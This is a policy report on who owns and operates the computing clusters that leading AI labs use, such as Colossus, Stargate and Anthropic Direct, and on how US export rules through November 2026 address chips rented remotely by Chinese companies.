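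The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true private share may be even higher. But "private" is too broad a category for judging oversight, because it includes both cloud companies with thousands of customers and labs that don't share their clusters.

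Epoch AI breaks down ownership by company, starting from chip sales and using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to assign the chips to buyers. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All of them except Meta run large cloud businesses.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best figures on the labs themselves. It covers five leading developers and measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

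| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Who owned most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
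| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | The developer itself |

The two labs that rent account for a little under half of the total:

(1,743,000 + 1,190,000) ÷ 6,127,000 ≈ 48 percent

This figure is rough, and the share could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 64 percent if the errors in all five estimates pushed it the same way. It also counts all of Meta's compute as its own, although Meta began renting some from cloud companies in late 2025.

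The share from independent providers is smaller. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and develop competing models, and without Anthropic's compute the share falls to about 28 percent. All of that is OpenAI's, and some of it comes from Microsoft, a major OpenAI shareholder.

The figures also include the computing power that labs use to answer users' questions. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between this work and research in 2025. Less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments instead of final training runs. The 48 percent therefore measures how much of the leading labs' capacity an outside company could observe, and the share for the largest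 training runs could be quite different.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI also keeps a directory of individual data centers, which currently lists 99. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers find the sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimate their power and computing capacity. The directory covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States. About 80 percent of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the real value. The directory is less reliable on who uses each site, because labs and cloud companies often keep their contracts secret.

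The five largest sites by computing power have five different owners. Epoch AI ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, first with 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which led an earlier count, is third with 818,000, followed by Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta with about 770,000 each. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than four days if SpaceXAI used the whole site, based on Heim and colleagues' ratio of chips to days.

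### SpaceXAI and Meta: building and owning

Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Construction of its Colossus 1 cluster began in April 2024, and the first 100,000 chips were running just over four months later, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. The cluster had doubled in size by February 2025.

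SpaceX has since moved its main training work to Colossus 2. It wrote in its IPO prospectus that it was training Grok 5 there (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX's AI division holds and runs the chips, and nobody outside the company has the usage records needed to report the run.

Outside investors or construction partners own part of some of xAI's data centers, often through a company set up for that purpose. Meta mostly uses its own chips, but its planned Hyperion data center will have a similar ownership structure. Epoch AI still counts such sites as belonging to the technology company, because it wants to know who controls the computing power. A law that required "the owner" to report might apply not to the technology company but to an investment company that doesn't know what the cluster is used for.

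### OpenAI at Stargate: a site for one customer

Cloud companies build and equip very large sites for OpenAI under the name Stargate. At the Abilene site, Oracle owns the chips and provides computing power to OpenAI as a cloud service. The site has 824 MW for computing equipment. By comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet drew about 1,900 MW at the end of 2025.

Oracle's arrangement with OpenAI is the closest, among those in use at the largest sites, to what the know-your-customer proposals were designed for. Oracle has the billing and allocation records, so it could report a training run just as well as OpenAI could. It also uses its AI chips mainly for cloud customers, so it competes with OpenAI less than Google or Microsoft does. But OpenAI is the site's only customer, so cutting off service would leave Oracle with a very large unused data center.

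### Anthropic at Colossus 1: renting from a rival

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the site to its other data centers. This suggests that combining several sites into one training cluster is still hard, even for a company that owns all of them. But Pilz and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have reportedly trained models across more than one cluster.

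The deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips. By October, it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, paying about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After early 2027, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

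SpaceX calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements," and for oversight purposes it is an ordinary cloud provider. It holds and operates the chips, and it could report what Anthropic does with them in as much detail as any cloud company could. Losing its tenant would also do less harm to SpaceX than to Oracle. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models.

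The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers, so it may matter less for training than its size suggests. Still, the case suggests that labs are not steadily leaving the cloud, since the developer that had gone furthest in owning its chips became a cloud provider to its competitors. Google also rents from SpaceX, and so does Reflection AI, a smaller lab that will pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

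### Anthropic Direct: leasing the chips

Anthropic also leases computing equipment under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, secure the power and manage the data center (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It expects a growing share of its compute spending to follow this model.

Anthropic still buys little outright. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The first Anthropic Direct site opened in 2026. Anthropic says most of the additional chips it has reserved through Google and the chip company Broadcom will be in the United States.

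This arrangement divides the work of a cloud company among several firms. One of them, Fluidstack, announced in November 2025 that it would build custom data centers for Anthropic in New York and Texas. Lockwood, who publishes notes on AI infrastructure, describes a chain in which a third company develops the site, Fluidstack appears to install and run the chips, and Google promises to cover Fluidstack's lease if Fluidstack cannot pay. A separate company may own the chips. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, one such company bought Google chips, leases them to Anthropic, and has about $35 billion of debt.

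Which of these firms could report a training run depends on contracts that are mostly secret. The chips' legal owner probably could not, because it collects the same rent whether or not they are in use. Fluidstack might be able to report one if it runs the machines. A foreign lab that leased chips this way and managed them itself might have fallen outside the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud customers.

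| Case | Who holds the chips | Who operates them | Who could report a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI at Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI only |
| OpenAI at Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle and OpenAI |
| Anthropic at Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI and Anthropic |
| Anthropic Direct | Leasing companies | Partners such as Fluidstack | Anthropic, and perhaps the partner that runs the machines |

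### Why labs want their own computers

Cost is one reason. At the June price, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX was $15 billion a year, while Epoch AI estimates that all of Colossus 1, including the building, cost $12.9 billion. This comparison makes ownership look cheaper than it is, because the rent also covered about 100,000 chips at Colossus 2, and an owner has to pay for electricity and staff. But a lab that expects to need a cluster for several years has good reason to look for a cheaper option, and Anthropic told investors it expects long-term economic advantages from Anthropic Direct.

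Egan and Heim had expected most labs to keep renting because building was impractical. Leasing has made building more practical, since landlords and lenders put up most of the money, relying on the lab's promise to pay. The drawback is a long commitment. Anthropic's leases for Broadcom equipment run for five years, and some of its contracts for power and buildings run for 20, whereas it could end its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

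Labs also worry about supply. Anthropic says that demand for its models regularly exceeds its compute and that it must order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which need chips for their own AI products. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs."

In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that these suppliers could "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements and use that knowledge to compete with it. This is a problem for oversight because a regulator would want cloud companies to have such knowledge, but the more a provider can learn about a customer's training, the more reason the customer has to leave, especially if the provider is a rival.

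Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists control and data privacy as further reasons for companies to buy their own compute. A private cluster could also make model weights harder to steal, since fewer outsiders would have access to the machines. But the lab would have to provide the guards and network defenses that a large cloud company already has, so a small lab might end up less secure.

### What suppliers, landlords and lenders know

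A lab that leaves the cloud still has to deal with many other companies. Chip makers know how many chips they sold, but they often deliver to server assemblers and may not know where the chips end up. Utilities and landlords can see a site's power use, and lenders need to know what equipment secures their loans.

Some of this becomes public. TeraWulf, a data-center landlord, disclosed a 20-year lease of about 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky, which Cape Fear Advisors count among Anthropic's commitments. If all of that power went to computing equipment as efficient as the chips at Abilene, the campus would have:

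401 MW × (1,019,000 ÷ 824 MW) ≈ 496,000 H100-equivalents

That is enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days. A regulator could therefore learn from a landlord that a lab will have the capacity for a very large run, and roughly when. The regulator could not tell from the lease whether the lab will train a model there or serve customers.

No general US rule requires any of these companies to report a training run. They publish some information, mostly for investors, but the coverage is patchy. SpaceX argued to the SEC that it did not have to file its Anthropic contracts, partly because either side could leave at short notice. It has not named Anthropic in its filings since June, though its later reports mention a large "Customer B," which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The new terms became public in October only because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A lab that stays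 private and borrows from private lenders could avoid most of this disclosure.

Cloud companies have no general duty to report training runs either, so renting and owning would differ for oversight only in an investigation. The government could compare Oracle's records of a run at Abilene with OpenAI's account. For a run at Colossus 2, it would have only SpaceXAI's records and rougher evidence such as the site's power use.

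### Google as provider and developer

Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly under half of this went to Google DeepMind. Google uses the rest for its other products and its cloud customers, who include Anthropic and Meta.

A know-your-customer rule would make Google check and record what Anthropic does on Google's chips. If the rule also covered in-house use, as Heim and colleagues recommend, Google would be reporting on its own lab, DeepMind, though the record keeping would probably be easy because Google already has to divide its chips between DeepMind, its cloud business and its other products.

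## 2023 to October 2026: training abroad and the export rules that follow the buyer

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern sales of American technology to other countries, stayed in force after the revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025. BIS administers these rules and has used them since 2022 to keep the best AI chips from China. The EAR then became the main US law that applied to people who bought chips instead of renting them, although it was not designed to reveal what anyone trained.

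Part of the reason is that export controls have a permanent legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and do not depend on an executive order. The Act also lets BIS change its rules without first asking for public comment, so several of the chip rules took effect on the day they were published or within days.

### What an export license covers

The EAR applies when a controlled item leaves the United States (an export), moves between two foreign countries (a re-export) or changes hands within one (an in-country transfer). It covers every item in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and many foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US license to be shipped to Malaysia. BIS looks at what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

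A training run is none of these events, because the chips don't move. An American lab that installs chips in Texas is not exporting them. A foreign lab that has lawfully imported a cluster can train any number of models on it without telling BIS, unless its license limits training or requires reporting.

Renting out a chip is not an export either. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces this position to three advisory opinions. In 2009, BIS concluded that a company supplying computing capacity is not the exporter of data that a customer produces with it and sends abroad. In 2011, it decided that the provider therefore needed no export licenses for foreign IT staff who could see controlled data on its network. In 2014, it concluded that letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export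 of that software.

BIS wrote these opinions to answer particular companies' questions and never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud. They became much more important after 2022, when BIS began restricting chips that Chinese customers could still use over a network, as Shenzhen University did through Amazon.

### The headquarters test

The first chip controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could get around them by ordering through a subsidiary in a country they did not cover. BIS later cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had done this.

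On November 17, 2023, BIS added a license requirement for exporters sending advanced AI chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia and Iran.

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders 10,000 chips. The seller has to trace the chain of ownership upward. If a Singaporean company owns the Malaysian one and a company in Shanghai owns the Singaporean one, the seller needs a license. If the chain ends in Singapore, the test does not apply, even if every customer of the Malaysian data center is Chinese. The test also does not cover lenders, although a lender can have a lot of influence over a company that owes it money.

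This was the first US measure to deal directly with self-owned compute abroad, since it applied to labs that bought chips for their own data centers as well as to cloud companies. But it could only prevent such labs from getting chips. It gave BIS no information about labs that passed the test, and an American lab with a data center in Europe would always pass.

### Approved data centers abroad

On October 2, 2024, BIS extended its existing "validated end user" program to foreign data centers. American suppliers can ship to validated end users, foreign companies that BIS has checked in advance, under one general authorization instead of applying for a license each time.

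According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must all approve a data center. The operator must commit to extensive physical and digital security and report on its operations. It may also have to let officials review the site in person, and the host government may have to give assurances. BIS then publishes the operator's name and the site's location in the regulations.

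An approved operator would have been under closer oversight than any data center in the United States. It would have had to accept reporting and inspections whether it rented out its chips or trained its own models on them. A lab with its own data center abroad could therefore have been subject to an outside check. In the United States, only a cloud provider's records could provide such a check.

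The program was voluntary, however, and its only benefit was relief from individual licenses. Operators had nothing to gain from it in countries where chips needed no license, which in 2024 included much of Southeast Asia. The program could become a general system of oversight only if BIS required licenses almost everywhere, which it tried to do three months later.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced chips to any buyer abroad. The bureau would judge applications by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient agreed to. Most companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply.

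The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could receive chips with few limits. China and the other countries under arms embargoes could expect refusals. Most of the world, including Israel, was in a middle group, where the rule capped each country's chip imports from 2025 to 2027.

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The cap for a middle-group country was 790 million:

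790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A country that put its whole three-year allowance into one cluster could have finished a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 108 days, based on Heim and colleagues' ratio of chips to days. The cap would therefore have allowed a country to train a single frontier model at the scale of 2024, but not to build anything like the sites that American companies were building at home.

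Small orders were exempt, and companies with approved status could exceed the national caps. An American company with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group.

BIS acknowledged that American developers might need to build large clusters overseas to stay ahead. Under the Diffusion Rule, an American lab would have needed a license or an exception to ship its own chips to its own data center abroad. BIS would have known about the site and could have attached conditions. No earlier rule had done this for an American lab in a friendly country.

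The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, which developers do not publish, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS wanted developers to store such weights abroad only under strict security, which would have affected a lab that trained a model at home and then copied it to an overseas office. This was the closest export controls had come to regulating the result of a training run, though a lab could still have trained the model in the United States without asking BIS.

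### The non-enforcement announcement of May 2025

Two days before the compliance date, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS promised to formally rescind and replace it. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) noted in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS had not published a replacement by June 2026.

The rule therefore remained in the regulations, but BIS declined to apply most of it. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement was itself a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress before it could formally take effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt expect little practical change, because the office cannot force BIS to enforce anything. But a company shipping chips to a middle-group country now had to rely on a press release whose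 legal standing was in doubt.

BIS issued guidance on AI training alongside the announcement. BIS warned that an exporter might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a customer headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also applied to Americans who supported such training in other ways.

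With this guidance, BIS finally addressed training runs, but only a narrow set of them. A Chinese company training a chatbot or a coding model on rented chips in Malaysia would not normally have met the conditions. The guidance also depended on what the exporter knew, and a chip seller usually has no way to learn what its customer's customers are training.

### H200 chips and their remote users

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on sales to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory, falls below both limits. BIS's default had been to refuse licenses for such chips. It would now judge each application on its merits, provided the chips were going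 from the United States to a user in China or Macau and the exporter met a list of conditions.

Some conditions protect American buyers. The sale must not delay orders in the United States, and total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from every shipment to confirm what the chips can do.

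Other conditions cover remote access. The Chinese recipient must have rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. It must also manage and limit the computing services it sells, for both training and running models. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

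BIS had thus imposed a form of the know-your-customer rule on data centers in China, while American cloud companies still had no such duty. It could do this because a company that wants a license has to accept the terms. A recipient that refuses or makes a false statement can lose its future supply. Checking compliance is harder, because BIS would have to find out who is logging in to a data center in China, where it cannot expect to inspect freely.

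The conditions are also much weaker for a Chinese lab that buys H200s for its own use. It has no outside customers to screen or remote clients to list. It must not use the chips for military purposes, but none of the conditions BIS summarized requires it to report the size or purpose of a training run. Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip exports, estimates that about 40,000 H200s reached mainland China after the US government first allowed the sales in December 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). If one lab had all of them in a single cluster, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four and a half months.

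The new policy applied only within China, and BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A company in Shanghai could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data center there than for one in Malaysia, even though American officials or the chip maker could visit the Malaysian site more easily.

### The tiered draft of early 2026

The Commerce Department also worked on a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. In late February 2026, it sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relies on reporting by Reuters, describes three levels based on the number of GB300s, a newer and much faster Nvidia chip than the H100:

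| Size of the order | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 chips | A quick approval |
| Medium-sized clusters | Permission to apply, then a license; disclosure of the operator's business and its use of the site; on-site inspections by US officials |
| 200,000 chips or more for one organization in one country | Direct talks with the US government, security assurances from the host government, and investment in American AI infrastructure |

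The levels were fairly well chosen for training. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost 15 years on 1,000 H100s and 27 days on 200,000. GB300s would be faster, but the smallest level would still have ruled out any serious attempt at a frontier model. A lab that built its own medium-sized cluster would have had to disclose how it was used and let inspectors in, which is roughly what Heim and colleagues recommended for developers without an outside provider.

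The investment requirement caused most of the controversy. Earlier licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required buyers to match each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. Applying the same requirement to other countries could have doubled the cost of a large cluster.

Soon afterward, the government removed the draft from its list of pending rules without explanation. An American official told Reuters that it had only been an early draft. The withdrawal also eliminated the proposed inspections and disclosure requirement, which did not depend on the investment clause and might have had more support on their own.

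### The guidance of May 31, 2026

When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it moved the part of the headquarters test that covered the most powerful chips into the section with the new worldwide license requirement. After BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, some companies asked whether the older headquarters test for Chinese-owned buyers had lapsed too.

More than a year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which states that the test had applied throughout. An exporter still needs a license to send these chips to a company, wherever it is located, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's promise not to enforce applies only to other buyers.

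The guidance includes an exception for data centers that already have the chips. "Bona fide" operators who otherwise follow the regulations may keep using, storing and servicing them until BIS decides otherwise. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when it would decide. A Chinese-owned data center in Southeast Asia could plausibly rely on this exception to keep training on chips it bought during the year of confusion. BIS did not ask such operators to identify themselves, so the guidance produced no list of the clusters involved.

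### Chinese companies and chips outside China

The best-documented case of Chinese companies using a large stock of chips abroad involves Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore. Grunewald, drawing on reporting by Bloomberg and others, writes that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in data centers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

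Renting out the chips was generally legal, as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed met that condition less clearly than its registration suggests. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, who said that most of the directors were in China. Grunewald remarks that it almost looks as if Megaspeed were a Chinese company, or as if Alibaba owned the chips. The headquarters test works poorly in such cases because it depends on where a company is run from and who its parent is, and the company can arrange both.

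The case came to light through a government investigation and press reports, not through any report by the data centers. Singapore's authorities investigated Megaspeed in 2025 over alleged financial improprieties, according to Tatlow's *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (2026). The New York Times wrote about the company that October, and Bloomberg published the import figures in December. The case became far better known in November 2026, when Nvidia investigated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia had reinstated him by November 23, according to AFP's *AI and spies* (2026).

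American officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China, which would be smuggling. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified substantially all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

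The US government had no register of the chips, so it had to ask the seller to count them, and a year later the count was still in dispute. It knew even less about how the chips were used. Public reports show what Megaspeed bought and name some of its customers, but they do not show which models those customers trained. If all 136,000 chips had been as fast as an H100 and in one cluster, they could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in 40 days. They were spread over several sites, so the largest possible run was smaller, but outsiders cannot work out by how much.

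Newspapers have uncovered other arrangements. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers. That November, it reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecom company owned in Jakarta. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese technology group Tencent had access to most of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips that the Japanese company Datasection ran in Osaka.

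The Jakarta cluster would take years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The Osaka cluster would take about a year if its Blackwell chips were only as fast as H100s, and they are faster. A company from outside China owned the chips in each case, so the headquarters test did not apply.

*Jensen Huang's affair will shut back-door trade of AI chips to China* (Sier, 2026) describes a sprawling network of data centers in Southeast Asia that serves Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Grunewald thinks smuggled chips and chips used remotely together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Smuggling and remote use are both hard to measure, and the estimate depends on cases that journalists or prosecutors happened to find.

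In one of those cases, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company named OBON had reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that these servers would have needed more than 100 MW of power, while all of Thailand's data centers together had only a few hundred. A regulator that compared chip orders with local power supplies could have noticed the mismatch before the servers shipped.

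The table below shows how the export rules apply to several buyers who want computing power in Malaysia. It leaves out special cases such as military use.

| Who gets the computing power, and how | Rules that BIS enforced in October 2026 | AI Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips | License needed; BIS presumes it will refuse | The same |
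| A Singaporean company buys chips and rents them to a Chinese company | Generally no license | License for the Singaporean company, except for small orders |
| An American lab sends its own chips to its own site | No license | License or an exception, so BIS could have learned of the site |
| An American lab rents from a Malaysian company | No license | License for the Malaysian company, except for small orders |

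### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing the gap in export rules between buying chips and renting them. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it again in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0, and the full House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22.

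The *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can regulate, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licenses for such access and punish companies that provided it without one.

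The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS wrote rules on which items and users needed a license. BIS would have to inform two congressional committees about the risk, the method and the economic effects, but would not need their approval.

Supporters argued that export controls make little sense if a company can rent chips it is barred from buying. Representative Michael Baumgartner gave the example of a Chinese firm seeking to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data center. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a license for such a rental. Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, added that the Diffusion Rule had included steps against remote access and that President Trump had rescinded it without replacing it. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with three colleagues in December 2025, said that BIS currently has no authority to require a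 license for training a model remotely on American chips.

Nobody spoke against the bill in the House debate, though 22 members voted no. The most substantial concerns come from lawyers who advise cloud companies. Latham & Watkins notes that the bill covers remote access to any item under the EAR, which includes far more than AI chips. The firm advises companies to plan for losing access to the cloud while a license application is pending. The bill's definition also includes access on a "negligent" basis, so a provider could be at fault for failing to notice who its customer was, although the bill does not lower the standard for criminal charges.

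The House could have limited these problems with a narrower text. The Senate version lists examples of concerning access, such as training models that could help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Such a list would give companies a better idea of what to look for, but a provider cannot normally see what a customer is training, and many general-purpose models might qualify.

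The bill's definition applies even when no cloud company is involved. If an American lab owns a cluster in Texas and a foreign employee logs in from an overseas office, that counts as access by a foreign person over a network. BIS could therefore write rules that cover some private clusters. It would have little reason to do so for a lab in an allied country, and the rules would not cover an American engineer at the same office. The bill also would not require anyone to report a training run, unless BIS made reports a condition of a license.

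The Senate Banking Committee has had the Senate version since December 2025. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks the House bill, lists the bill's arrival in the Senate on January 13, 2026, as its last action. In June, a coalition letter published by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress to pass the act along with other chip bills and to make American cloud providers identify their customers. A month later, three of those other bills were set to join the Senate's annual defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The three bills covered chip sales, chip tracking and chipmaking equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act was not among them.

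A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in the House on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that earns a large share of its income from one Chinese customer would have little incentive to report.

In November 2026, before the Senate acted, BIS issued a rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

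## November 2026: the US rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies

In October 2026, a Singaporean company could generally buy Nvidia chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company without a US license. Since November 19, it has usually needed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the sale of an advanced chip depend partly on who will use it over a network. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before public comment. BIS could still change the details, as comments are due by January 19, 2027.

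### A license that depends on the data center's customers

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close ally. The license requirement also covers related software and technology, and computers that contain the chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

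For example, a Taiwanese manufacturer would need a license before shipping servers it sold to a Malaysian data center that has agreed to rent them to Alibaba. It would still need one if the data center rented them to Alibaba through a reseller, because the rule also covers indirect access. If the data center has no Chinese customers and the manufacturer has no reason to expect any, section 744.24 does not apply to the sale.

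Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS has created a kind of know-your-customer duty for foreign data centers. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the countries concerned. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that a data center serving companies from these countries must identify its end users.

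BIS will decide applications case by case. A Chinese subsidiary that wants to buy the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of refusal, so renting chips should remain easier than owning them.

The rule requires no license for computing power used for "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social media company shows its users. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to enforce because it depends on what the customer runs, and a cluster that trains recommender systems could also train a language model. Workload classification might detect this, but only if the operator used it and the customer did not disguise the job.

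### The threshold in chips

BIS counts computing power as significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of AI training. On Heim and colleagues' ratio of chips to days, it would take nearly 20 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for orders of up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, described this as too little computing power to present significant national security risks. The exception was not for Chinese-owned buyers, but the comparison shows how cautiously the new figure was set.

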